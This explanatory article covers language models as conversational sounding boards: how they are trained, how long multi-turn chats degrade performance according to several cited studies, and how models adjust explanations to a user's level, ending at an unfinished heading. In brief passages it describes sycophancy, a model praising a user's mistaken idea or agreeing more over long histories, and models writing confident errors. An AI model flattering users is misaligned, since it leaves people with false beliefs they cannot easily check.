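# Language models as a knowledgeable but fallible sounding board: long conversations, level adjustment and their limits

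## What it means to use a language model as a sounding board

A language model is a program that developers train first to predict text and then to answer as an assistant. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write emails and fix code, and also to think aloud. Someone who uses a model as a sounding board explains an unfinished idea to it, gets questions, corrections or alternatives back, then restates the idea and carries on.

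In an invented example, a woman who last studied physics at fourteen tells a language model that the sky must be blue because it reflects the sea. The model replies that the colour comes from air molecules, which scatter short-wavelength light much more than long-wavelength light, in proportion to one over the fourth power of the wavelength. When she writes that she is lost, the model drops the formula. It explains that sunlight is a mixture of colours, and that air scatters the blue part in all directions while most of the red goes straight through, so blue light reaches her eye from every part of the sky. She objects that violet has an even shorter wavelength than blue, so the sky ought to be violet. The model agrees that violet scatters more, but adds that sunlight contains less violet and that human eyes respond to it weakly.

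The physics in this exchange came from knowledge the model stored during training. Its second reply made sense only because it was given a running transcript that included its first reply and the user's complaint. Leaving out the formula was level adjustment, a change in vocabulary and detail to suit the person. The user thought of the violet objection herself, and it may be the most valuable part of the conversation, since she could not have raised it without following the explanation.

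The model could instead have made a confident error, writing just as fluently that nitrogen is a blue gas. Or it could have praised the sea theory and helped her build on it, which would be sycophancy, agreement at the expense of accuracy. A beginner has little basis for telling either reply from a good one.

### How a conversational model is made, and how it replies

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "the sky is", a well-trained model gives "blue" a high probability and "Tuesday" a tiny one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The model gets better at predicting physics text partly because its numbers come to encode what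 physics texts keep repeating, such as facts about scattered light, without anyone entering those facts by hand.

ChatGPT surprised Vasilaki (2025), who researches learning in brains and machines. In *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, she infers that if a program trained to predict probable text so often produces accurate and non-trivial answers, the training text must contain a great deal of correct knowledge. That seems right, but the text also contains a great deal that is wrong, and prediction alone does not separate the two.

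At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may well add five more, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, using the same prediction method. Then people, or other models standing in for them, compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and further training shifts the model towards the sort of answer they prefer, which is one way it can pick up a habit of agreeing. Developers also train recent models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of publicly shared chats, notes that companies typically keep tuning their chatbots on conversation logs and human feedback after release.

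To write a reply, the program takes the whole conversation so far as one text, usually with some instructions from the developer at the top. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get differently worded answers. Many current models write working notes before the visible reply, and many can run a web search and add the results to the text, but they still generate their notes and replies one token at a time.

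The transcript serves the purpose that memory serves in a human conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 38 students at American colleges a single continuous chat to use for two weeks, and their website sent the full history to the model with each new message. The history averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens per student. A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once, but any text within that limit can affect the next reply.

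The model's stored numbers do not change during the conversation. As Vasilaki puts it, the model simulates adaptation inside the conversation and does not learn from it. The beginner's confusion about scattering can change those numbers only if the developer later trains the model on the log. A product may also save a summary about her for future chats, but the summary is only text added to the model's input.

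### Beside a book, a search engine, a tutor and a silent listener

People had ways to test ideas before chatbots, and each of them still does something that a chatbot does badly.

A textbook's author has decided what a reader needs to learn first, an editor has usually checked the text, and it will read the same tomorrow. It also covers what a beginner would not know to ask about, but it cannot respond to questions. *Humans Are About to Learn Like Never Before*, a 2024 essay by David Cain on his blog Raptitude, compares books to old strings of Christmas lights, where missing one bulb may leave the rest dark. With a chatbot, Cain starts from whatever confuses him and asks for analogies until one works. He is one man who has trouble keeping his attention on print, and he measured nothing, but his account does show how a chatbot differs from a book. One of his readers pointed out a drawback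 in the comments, objecting that books lead people into territory they would not have thought to enter.

A search engine returns several documents, which a reader can compare. Chatbots that search the web come closer to this, though they still tend to give the answer first and the sources second, if at all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these cases and contained a written-out web address in 1.33%. Some links may be missing from the saved chats, so the true difference could be smaller, but many links would have to be missing to eliminate it.

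Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases and otherwise carried on. Those who carried on did not necessarily believe the answer, since they may have checked it elsewhere. A language model labelled the cases, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels for checking and challenging. When users do ask a question like "are you sure?", they are asking the same system that made the claim.

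A good human tutor notices a frown, remembers last week's mistake, and would probably have asked the beginner to explain scattering in her own words before going on to violet. A model can also ask for an explanation, but often only if the user tells it to. Tutors, however, are in short supply. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) cites a review of 89 randomized studies that found consistent gains from tutoring in reading and mathematics, and names the supply of individual attention as the longstanding constraint. OpenAI sells a substitute and so has reason to stress the shortage, but the shortage is real. A chatbot is available late on a Sunday and can keep simplifying an explanation, and the user doesn't have to look foolish in front of another person. Even so, the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), acknowledges that AI cannot replace a teacher's judgment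 or the work that students must do to learn. Controlled trials are needed to establish how much people learn from a model.

The silent listener is perhaps the most instructive item on the list. Programmers have a habit of explaining a faulty program line by line to a rubber duck, and they often find the fault halfway through. The duck contributes nothing, so any benefit comes from having to put the problem into words. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, contributed little more than the duck does. Raptitude describes from memory a home-computer version with ten or twelve canned responses, most of them some form of "tell me more".

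The case for using a language model as a sounding board is that it can add something, though it does not always do so. Vasilaki, drawing on long use of ChatGPT, describes four styles of response: mirroring the user's words with a little polish, parroting common formulas, flattering, and adding a new idea or framing. Her list is based on one person's conversations, and she makes no claim about how common each style is. It is still a fair test of a sounding board, because only the last style clearly improves on talking to a rubber duck. Mirroring may be worse than silence, because the user gets her own idea back in better prose and it looks like a second opinion.

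### Exploratory learning

In exploratory learning, a person chooses the questions and revises them along the way, without a fixed syllabus. The beginner, who had no assignment to complete, set out to ask about reflection and ended up asking about violet light.

Homework help differs on this point. Someone else has set the question, it has a right answer, and there is a deadline. Students can learn from the help, but they can also stop as soon as they have the answer. Having a task done is different again. Someone who asks for a cover letter wants the letter and may not want to understand how to write one, so it isn't a failure if they learn nothing.

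These purposes are hard for an outside observer to tell apart, because the same words can serve all of them. "Explain why the sky is blue" might come from a curious adult or from a pupil who will paste the reply into a worksheet. The companies' own categories don't separate these uses either. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) divides messages into asking for information, doing (the user wants an output) and expressing views or feelings. Asking includes most exploratory learning, but also simple lookups such as last night's football score.

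In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish exploring from solution-seeking by having a language model score each student message. Questions about process, links between concepts and hypothetical cases counted as exploring, while requests for a direct answer or a template counted as solution-seeking. The index for a conversation is the exploratory weight divided by the total weight, so it ranges from 0 for pure solution-seeking to 1 for pure exploration. Scores from the best model they tested correlated at 0.72 with human judgments, which is respectable for a distinction this hard to draw.

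In 500 conversations from university courses, students mainly extracted answers from chatbots. Where the chatbot was optional, 59% of the semester's use fell in a single exam week. Some of the chatbots had instructions to hold answers back and ask guiding questions, but this helped less than their designers probably hoped. These findings come from students with assignments, so they don't show how people use a chatbot out of curiosity, with no deadline or marks to gain.

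Students' coursework conversations with language models show some of the features of using a sounding board. For *AI in the Wild*, Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026) collected 2,078 chat logs volunteered by 821 students at the Technion in Israel. About half of the students' messages concerned the task or the subject itself. Roughly 30% followed up on something the model had written earlier, and roughly 20% shared the student's own work. The last figure matters most here, because a sounding board needs something to respond to, and it was higher in courses with open-ended writing than in mathematical ones. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers did not compare its labels with human ones, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

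*Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026) examines people teaching themselves. Some participants asked about a concept's attributes, related concepts and real-world consequences, and told the model to change perspective. One deliberately reworded the same question several times because a single wording tended to get an overly general reply.

If exploratory learning means that the person chooses the questions, chatbots complicate it, because they now end many replies by suggesting where to go next. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied the full ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users, who had obtained them under European data-protection law and donated them. In 18.3% of exchanges, users followed a direction that the model had proposed. The share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11% to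 almost 50% between December 2022 and January 2026. A good suggestion can show a beginner what there is to learn, as a textbook's table of contents does. But a user who only accepts suggestions is no longer choosing the questions, and nobody has planned the order in which the topics come up.

### How many people do this, and for how long

The potential audience is very large. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT as of August, and that asking is the largest category of use outside work. How many of them are learning depends on what counts as learning. Blockchain News' *Over 300M Weekly ChatGPT Users Unlock New Learning Opportunities, Says OpenAI* (2026) relays a company announcement from February that over 300 million people a week use ChatGPT to learn new skills or tasks, but this figure is second-hand and uses a broad definition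 of learning.

OpenAI's back-to-school report gives a narrower count of up to 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested their own knowledge. With a billion users, that is fewer than one such conversation a week for every fourteen people. Of these conversations, 58% included the learner's own attempt and 36% included a check for misconceptions. Messages about classwork and homework are more numerous, peaking at more than 460 million a week during term time in the United States alone. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell how much of this is productive practice and how much is searching for quick answers.

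Anthropic's figures for Claude also suggest that many people want something explained. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that explanations were the most common output, produced in 17% of all conversations and 25% of personal ones. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) classed 12% of conversations on Claude.ai in February as coursework, down from 19% in November, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

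Most users have short conversations. Researchers usually count a prompt and its reply together as one turn, which the table calls an exchange.

| Collection | Whose conversations | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, as cited by Jain and colleagues | Users of a free public chatbot who agreed to share their logs | 2.5 |
| WildChat, later and larger releases | The same service | 1.6 to 1.7 |
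| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for trying out models | 2.0 |
| ShareChat | People who made a chat public | 4.6 |
| Histories that Karnam and colleagues gathered | 300 regular ChatGPT users | 6.0 |

None of these samples represents all users. People who try a free demo have little reason to stay long, and people who publish a chat presumably pick one they found productive. Karnam and colleagues included only users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, 71% of whom named learning and education among their main uses. A few very long conversations also raise the averages. According to Yan and colleagues, the median conversation is a single exchange in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and two exchanges in ShareChat.

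The logs that Karidi and colleagues collected averaged about 6 turns in an English course and about 27 in organizational behaviour. Conversations seem to run longer when people are making something than when they are trying to understand something. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical work-related explanation used about a fifth of the tokens of the median work conversation. The beginner who asked about violet light needed only three exchanges, but her conversation is still longer than the median in any of the three public collections.

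## How a model keeps track of a long conversation, and where it fails

When the beginner objects that the sky should be violet, the model receives her objection along with the rest of their conversation so far. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, write the input at turn t as (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ), where each u is a message from the user and each a is a reply from the model. Much of the input in a long chat is therefore the model's own writing. This lets the conversation build on earlier messages, but early mistakes also remain in the input.

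### How earlier messages reach the next reply

A step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, from which it computes three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. Loosely speaking, the query encodes what kind of information would help at this point, the key encodes what kind a token can offer, and the value holds the information itself. The model scores every token so far by comparing its key with the current token's query. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and averages the values using those weights.

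The score of token j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where q is the current query, kⱼ is the token's key and d is the length of these lists. The token's weight is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, with many sets of queries and keys in each. One set might connect the "it" in "why isn't it violet?" with the sky, while another might give weight to the complaint about the formula.

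The model can adapt to the user only in this way, because its stored numbers stay fixed during the chat. The main benefit for her is that she can refer back. "Do the second example again, without the maths" is a complete request as long as the second example is in the transcript. She can also refine an idea over twenty messages without restating it each time, as she would have to with a search engine.

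Replies take more computation as the conversation grows. If each exchange adds 400 tokens, the fiftieth reply draws on about 20,000 tokens, and the fifty replies together draw on about half a million. Software can save the keys and values it has already computed, but in the standard design the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

### When the transcript outgrows the window

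The context window sets a hard limit on how much of a conversation a model can read at once, and its size varies between models. In an experiment described below, Phi-4 and OLMo-2-13B, two fairly small models, could not fit a summarising task of less than 20,000 tokens. The two-week student chats that Jain and colleagues collected averaged 34,000 tokens, so neither model could have read a typical one in full.

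A program can handle an overlong chat by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a model-written summary. Both methods lose information. A summary of the beginner's chat might keep "user is learning why the sky is blue" but omit that she once believed in the sea theory, which a good tutor would want to remember.

A memory profile carries facts about the user into later chats. Software selects these facts and stores them outside the model. If one of them is wrong, the model has no transcript to check it against.

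### The same instructions, at once or piece by piece

A model can have trouble with a conversation even when the transcript fits easily in its context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 single-message tasks from existing tests into pieces, then compared how models did when they got everything at once and when they got one piece per message. A revised version appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), and won a Best Paper Award, according to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

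In one of the problems, a boy called Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs to know how long it will take to reach 60. Two every 15 minutes is 8 an hour, so the pile grows by 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, and 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. In the version split across several messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and, last, the melting.

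Suppose a model answers after the fourth message. No one has mentioned melting yet, so it divides 60 by 20 and says 3 hours. When melting comes up, the model should discard that answer and start again from the rates. But the answer is now in the transcript, with working that looks sound, and the model may try to adjust it instead. It might reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, and answer 4.2 hours, forgetting that snowballs keep melting during the extra time. Both wrong answers are invented for illustration. The researchers use the problem to show how they split up an instruction, and they don't report any model's reply to it.

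They print one real failure. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had to work out a total number of calories, and it began by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept updating these invented descriptions as the facts came in, and ended with the calories for a single kind of muffin instead of the total.

The full experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message. The researchers ran each task ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 simulated chats. They graded every answer a model attempted during a chat and counted the best one, which gave the piecemeal format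 an advantage.

Even so, every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces, with an average drop of 39%. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. The simulated user also caused little of the loss. The researchers read a few hundred of the chats and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

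The paper also reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is hard to reconcile with the 39%. A fall from 90 to 65 is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. The 39% comes from dividing each piecemeal score by the matching single-message score and averaging the results, which gives 0.61. Averaged over all the models and tasks, the raw scores fall from about 67 to about 40. Both averages are low because models score low on captions and summaries in either format. The published scores therefore support the 39% but not the fall from 90 to 65, at least as an average over all the tasks.

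### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that the models can no longer solve some of the tasks, or that they solve them less consistently. To distinguish these, Laban and colleagues looked at how scores varied across the ten runs of each task. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, which is roughly how well a model does when a run goes well. Unreliability is the 90th-percentile score minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one.

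A model that averages 60% on ten tasks might solve the same six every time and never solve the other four, which gives it an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Another model with the same average might solve nine of the tasks about two times in three and never solve the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same task typically differed by about 50 points. Part of the contrast between aptitude and unreliability is arithmetic. On a task scored right or wrong, a model that drops from nearly always succeeding to succeeding two times in three will show a large gap between runs and no loss of aptitude. Still, the failures were mostly spread across tasks rather than concentrated in a few that had become impossible, so a user could have the same conversation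 twice and get a good result only once.

Turning down the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't solve this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it got the whole instruction at once, but about 30 when it got the pieces one by one. Some variation remains even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the chat. Extra reasoning before each reply didn't help either. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the others, possibly because their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

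### How an early answer does its damage

Several patterns in the logs fit the snowball explanation. In the coding and maths tasks, chats scored 30.9 on average when the model first tried to answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. Answers also grew longer as the chats went on, ending up 20% to 300% longer than when the same task was given in a single message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models kept adding to old drafts when they should have started again.

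In the summarising task, each message brought new documents and each summary had to cite its sources, so it was possible to see which messages a model drew on. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third. All the information was in the context window, but the models made less use of what came in the middle.

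These are correlations, and an early answer might be a sign of a confusing problem as well as a cause of failure. Still, they suggest that the number of messages matters less than one might think. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight pieces, and most of the drop in performance already appeared with two. But they had chosen unusually complicated instructions, so a simple request in two parts may be safer.

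Gradual refinement can also undo work that was right the first time. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight-turn conversations about 542 programming tasks. The model wrote a program in the first turn, and the other seven turns changed the requirements. Between 40% and 73% of the programs, depending on the model, lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. For five of the six models, the largest losses came in the second or third turn, and later turns rarely restored what was lost. Tests can catch such losses in a program, but someone refining an argument over eight rounds would have to notice for herself that a good point from the second round had disappeared.

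### Newer models, and chats with the replies blanked out

All 15 models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the six tasks on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower when a model got the information in pieces rather than all at once, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest when it got everything at once, but Luna's scores dropped least.

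These gaps are much smaller than the 27-point gap between average scores in the original experiment, but not all of the difference is progress. GPT-4o was tested both times, and its gap shrank from about 28 points to about 19. The rerun used the lowest randomness setting and graded only the final reply, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Comparing models within the rerun is fairer, and there Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o.

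Li and colleagues also tested how the models' own earlier replies affected their final ones. They took finished piecemeal chats, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and left the user's messages unchanged. The same model then wrote its final reply again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, about half of the failures (303 of 595) became successes, but about 15% of the successes (195 of 1,329) became failures.

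The average score over all tasks rose by only 0.027, because there were far more successes that could be made worse than failures that could be fixed. Scores for issuing commands to other software rose by 0.223, while coding scores fell by 0.133, presumably because it helps to keep an unfinished program in the transcript. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. Shortening the transcript does not seem to explain the effect. In a subset of 264 chats, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies gave almost exactly the same improvement as writing it once.

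The researchers also blanked out one reply at a time in 237 chats that had gone badly. In 64% of those chats, at least one of these removals improved the result. But most removals made no difference, and about one in ten made the result worse. The replies whose removal helped were not reliably early or late in the chat. In Qwen3-14B, whose internal workings can be inspected, the amount of attention they received did not distinguish them from other replies either.

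Some of these reversals are probably luck, since a failed chat can succeed on a second try without any edits. When Li and colleagues made 60 of the most influential single edits three times each, 43 had the same kind of effect every time. The experiment also keeps the user's messages fixed, but a real person might have answered a different reply differently.

### Lost ability, mismatched intent or the model's own words

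The evidence mostly suggests that models keep their ability to solve tasks in a conversation. The same models solve the same tasks when given all the pieces together, and when the pieces arrive over several messages, their best runs are nearly as good.

Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They split the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, over all the things the user might intend:

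P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here I is a possible intent. P(R | I) measures how well the model carries out a clear request, and P(I | C) measures how well it infers the request from the conversation. They argue that a conversation reduces the second factor but doesn't affect the first. When a request is incomplete, a model fills in what a typical user would want, because its training rewards helpful answers more than questions. If the user then adds a detail without commenting on the answer, the model may take this as approval when the user meant it as a correction.

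This describes the snowball case well, but Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that larger models and better training cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The simulated user has revealed every piece of information by the last message, and models do well when given the same pieces as a list. Liu and colleagues also report a constant loss of about 60% across models, but in the original scores the models keep roughly 60% of their performance.

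The third possible cause is the model's own earlier replies, and the blanking experiment is the best evidence for it. About half of the failures remained after those replies were blanked out, so they can't be the only cause. This explanation is also compatible with the mismatch of intent. A model that misjudges what the user wants will answer the wrong question, and that answer stays in the transcript and influences the next one. Most plausibly, the two problems make each other worse while the model's underlying ability stays largely intact.

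### Repairs

Repeating the requirements might help if the trouble is that they are scattered through the transcript. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four of the six tasks. In one version, the simulated user added a final message that restated all the requirements. In the other, every message repeated all the earlier requirements before adding a new one.

| How the model got the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
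|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a recapitulation | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Recapitulation recovered about half of the loss, and restating at every turn between a fifth and a third. Warning the model beforehand that the instructions would come in pieces improved scores by only about 1%. In both the second and last rows, the model has the complete list by the final message, but in the last row it also has its own earlier attempts, and it scores more than 20 points lower. This is another reason to suspect that the model's own text contributes to the loss. It is also why the researchers suggest collecting the requirements and starting a fresh chat.

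Summaries and memory systems did little better. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini either a summary of the chat or facts retrieved by Mem0, a program that stores information about users. The average score rose from 53.6 to 54.7 with the summary and to 56.5 with Mem0, compared with 86.9 for the full instruction. This shows that reminding a model of the facts is not enough. Because these chats fit in the context window, the experiment didn't test how well a summary replaces a transcript that is too long.

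A second model, which Liu and colleagues call a mediator, helped more. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the main model answers only that. With the mediator, GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6 to 73.9. GPT-5.2, which had dropped from about 91 to 48.5 when the instructions came in pieces, recovered to 72.6. Liu and colleagues see this as support for their account of intent. But the rules their system generated for the mediator include taking facts only from the user and ignoring the AI's replies, so the mediator also removes the model's own past text, and the result fits either explanation.

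Training can go further than any of these. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They started with example chats in which the assistant waits, or asks for a missing detail, until it has enough information to answer. This step alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 44.7% to 55.6% on maths problems given in pieces, but it left the model too inclined to wait.

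The researchers then trained each model to match a copy of itself. The copy, the teacher, received all the pieces in a single message. The model being trained, the student, received them one at a time with its own replies in between. Training moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token of the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B rose to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it had originally scored with all the pieces in one message. The five models reached between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance, and four of them used fewer words.

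This is strong evidence that the models already had the ability, because the answers did not come from a more capable model. However, the method lowered the smallest model's score by 7.6 points when it got the pieces together. With a little extra training, the method also worked on database queries and software commands. Chen and colleagues note that their simulated users were cooperative and did not change their goals, although in a small test Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with users who gave a wrong number and later corrected it.

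### From problems with one answer to open discussion

In these experiments, a program played the user, each task had a reference answer or a score, and the last message always completed the instructions. The experiments therefore did not test conversations in which a person thinks aloud. Laban and colleagues describe their work as a stress test and say they cannot tell whether models get lost in more open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

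Based on their results, the researchers expect trouble when a model has to produce something, the request has several requirements, and each new requirement changes the whole answer. Translation lacks the last feature. When the researchers fed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document two sentences at a time, the translations scored about as well as when the models got the whole document at once, since each pair of sentences was more or less a separate task.

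Much explanatory conversation resembles the translation task. The beginner's question about violet light depends on the explanation just before it but doesn't overturn it, and a model can answer without reconciling a dozen earlier requirements. But if someone planning a community garden with a model's help mentions in her tenth message that the site floods every spring, the plants, paths and budget may all have to change, and a model that keeps editing its first plan could easily miss one of those changes.

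Factual questions seem to suffer less than the original tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that require combining two or more facts. A simulated user first said what it wanted to know and then added clues one by one. Accuracy fell by 17% when the models relied on what they had learned in training, and by 11.7% when a search system supplied documents. Results also varied 47% more from run to run. A search system adds another way to fail, because a half-finished question can bring up the wrong documents. Repeating the earlier clues nearly eliminated the loss for some of the search systems, so repetition helped them more than it helped in the original experiment.

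Real users could make things better or worse. Laban and colleagues think their figures are probably underestimates, because real people misunderstand terms, give up in frustration and sometimes ask for the impossible. But their simulated user rarely objected to a wrong answer, and a person who knows that snowballs are melting would probably say so as soon as she saw "3 hours".

That safeguard depends on the user noticing. Jay's friend knows about the melting, but the beginner doesn't know what a correct account of the sky should include, so she may take a mistaken assumption in the second reply for part of the subject. A long history can also make a model more likely to agree with its user, so her own early misunderstanding may persist along with the model's.

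## How a model fits an explanation to the user's level

A model can find the right level for an explanation from what a user says about herself, from her wording and questions, or from her reaction to an answer at the wrong level. The beginner who asked about the sky got an explanation she could follow only after she complained about a formula. She might have got one sooner if she had mentioned that she last studied physics at fourteen, or if the model had inferred from her theory about the sea that she knew little physics.

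Current models can do all of this to some extent, but less precisely than their fluency suggests. When their explanations don't match a beginner's level, they seem to be too advanced more often than too simple.

### Why predicting text leads to adjustment

A model learns to write differently for children and physicists without being programmed to, because its training text contains many questions with answers that tend to suit the people who asked. When a forum post asking why the sky is blue mentions a curious six-year-old, the reply usually describes sunlight bouncing around. An equation is more likely if the post mentions Rayleigh scattering, the physicists' name for what air does to light. Picking up these clues helps a model predict the next token, so training strengthens the calculations that detect them.

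Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a guess using evidence, shows how much a single clue can matter. In an invented example, half the people who ask about the colour of the sky are beginners and half are physics students, and 2% of the beginners and 40% of the students use the phrase "Rayleigh scattering". The probability that someone who uses the phrase is a student is then 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. A model's probabilities for the next token have to shift in roughly this way to match the training text, though the model does not do the calculation explicitly.

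Many messages contain no such clue, so post-training probably determines the level. Raters who compare two answers often know nothing about the person who asked, so they may prefer the one that suits a fairly educated general reader like themselves.

### Reading the user's education from inside a model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an estimate of the user's education inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023. As the model processes a token, each layer produces 5,120 intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers had language models write 4,500 conversations with made-up users who had some schooling, a high-school education or a college education. They then added to each conversation the start of a sentence in which the assistant assesses the user's education, and recorded the activations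 at that point.

They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, for each education level. It computes

probability = σ(w·x)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that training adjusts, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. On conversations that the researchers had held back, the best probes identified the education level 96% of the time.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations, replacing x with x + N·v, where v is a direction associated with one education level and N sets the size of the change. For each of 30 questions, they generated one reply with the activations shifted towards college education and one with them shifted towards some schooling. GPT-4 correctly identified which was which every time. The directions came from a second set of probes, trained on the user's last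 message without the added sentence. These probes still predicted education with 93% accuracy, which makes it less likely that the added sentence had prompted the guess.

This model's activations contained something closely tied to the user's education, and it affected the replies. It is less clear how well the probes would work on real people. When GPT-4 read the made-up conversations, it could not determine a user's education unless the user had stated it, so the probes may have relied partly on quirks in how language models imitate less educated people. Chen and colleagues also tested their system on 19 volunteers, and after six turns it was right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. But all 19 had college degrees, so the trial could not show whether the probes would recognise someone who left school early.

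### Easy words and assumed knowledge

An explanation can be hard because of its sentences or because of what the reader must already know. Baker points out in *Hiding Clear Ideas behind Unclear Words* that too many people treat confusion by words and confusion by ideas as the same thing. Researchers often measure only the words, because a program can do that instantly.

The best-known measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

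score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. By the usual interpretation, a score between 60 and 70 suits readers aged about 14, and a score above 90 suits readers aged about 11. The table applies the formula to two invented explanations of why the sky is blue.

| Explanation | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
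| Light makes each dipole in the air swing. The power it sends out goes as the fourth power of the rate of swing. Blue swings faster than red, so blue wins. | 31 | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Sunlight contains all the colours of the rainbow mixed together. When it travels through the atmosphere, tiny particles of air scatter the blue in all directions, while most of the red continues in a straight line. Wherever you look, some of that scattered blue light reaches your eyes. | 48 | 3 | 69 | 69 |

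The dipole version scores about 101 (206.835 − 1.015 × 10.33 − 84.6 × 1.129), which makes it easier than most children's books according to the formula. But it is useless to anyone who does not know what a dipole is (a pair of opposite charges, slightly apart) or why the fourth power matters. The beginner could follow the other version, even though it scores 32 points lower.

The score also doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or on the order of its words. The false claim "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea" gets a 94.

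Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, left the Flesch score out of their main results because earlier studies had found such scores unreliable. They measured total length, the number of separate facts, and jargon, which they defined as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. This is an improvement, but a word list cannot show which meaning of a word the reader needs. In the first explanation, "dipole" is the only plainly technical word, but the everyday words "power" and "swing" also have exact meanings in physics.

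Length is a poor guide too. In one of Panigrahi and August's examples, a model added a plain-language explanation of a difficult term, which made the text longer even though it had less jargon and fewer facts. Beginners often need this extra explanation.

### When the user states a level

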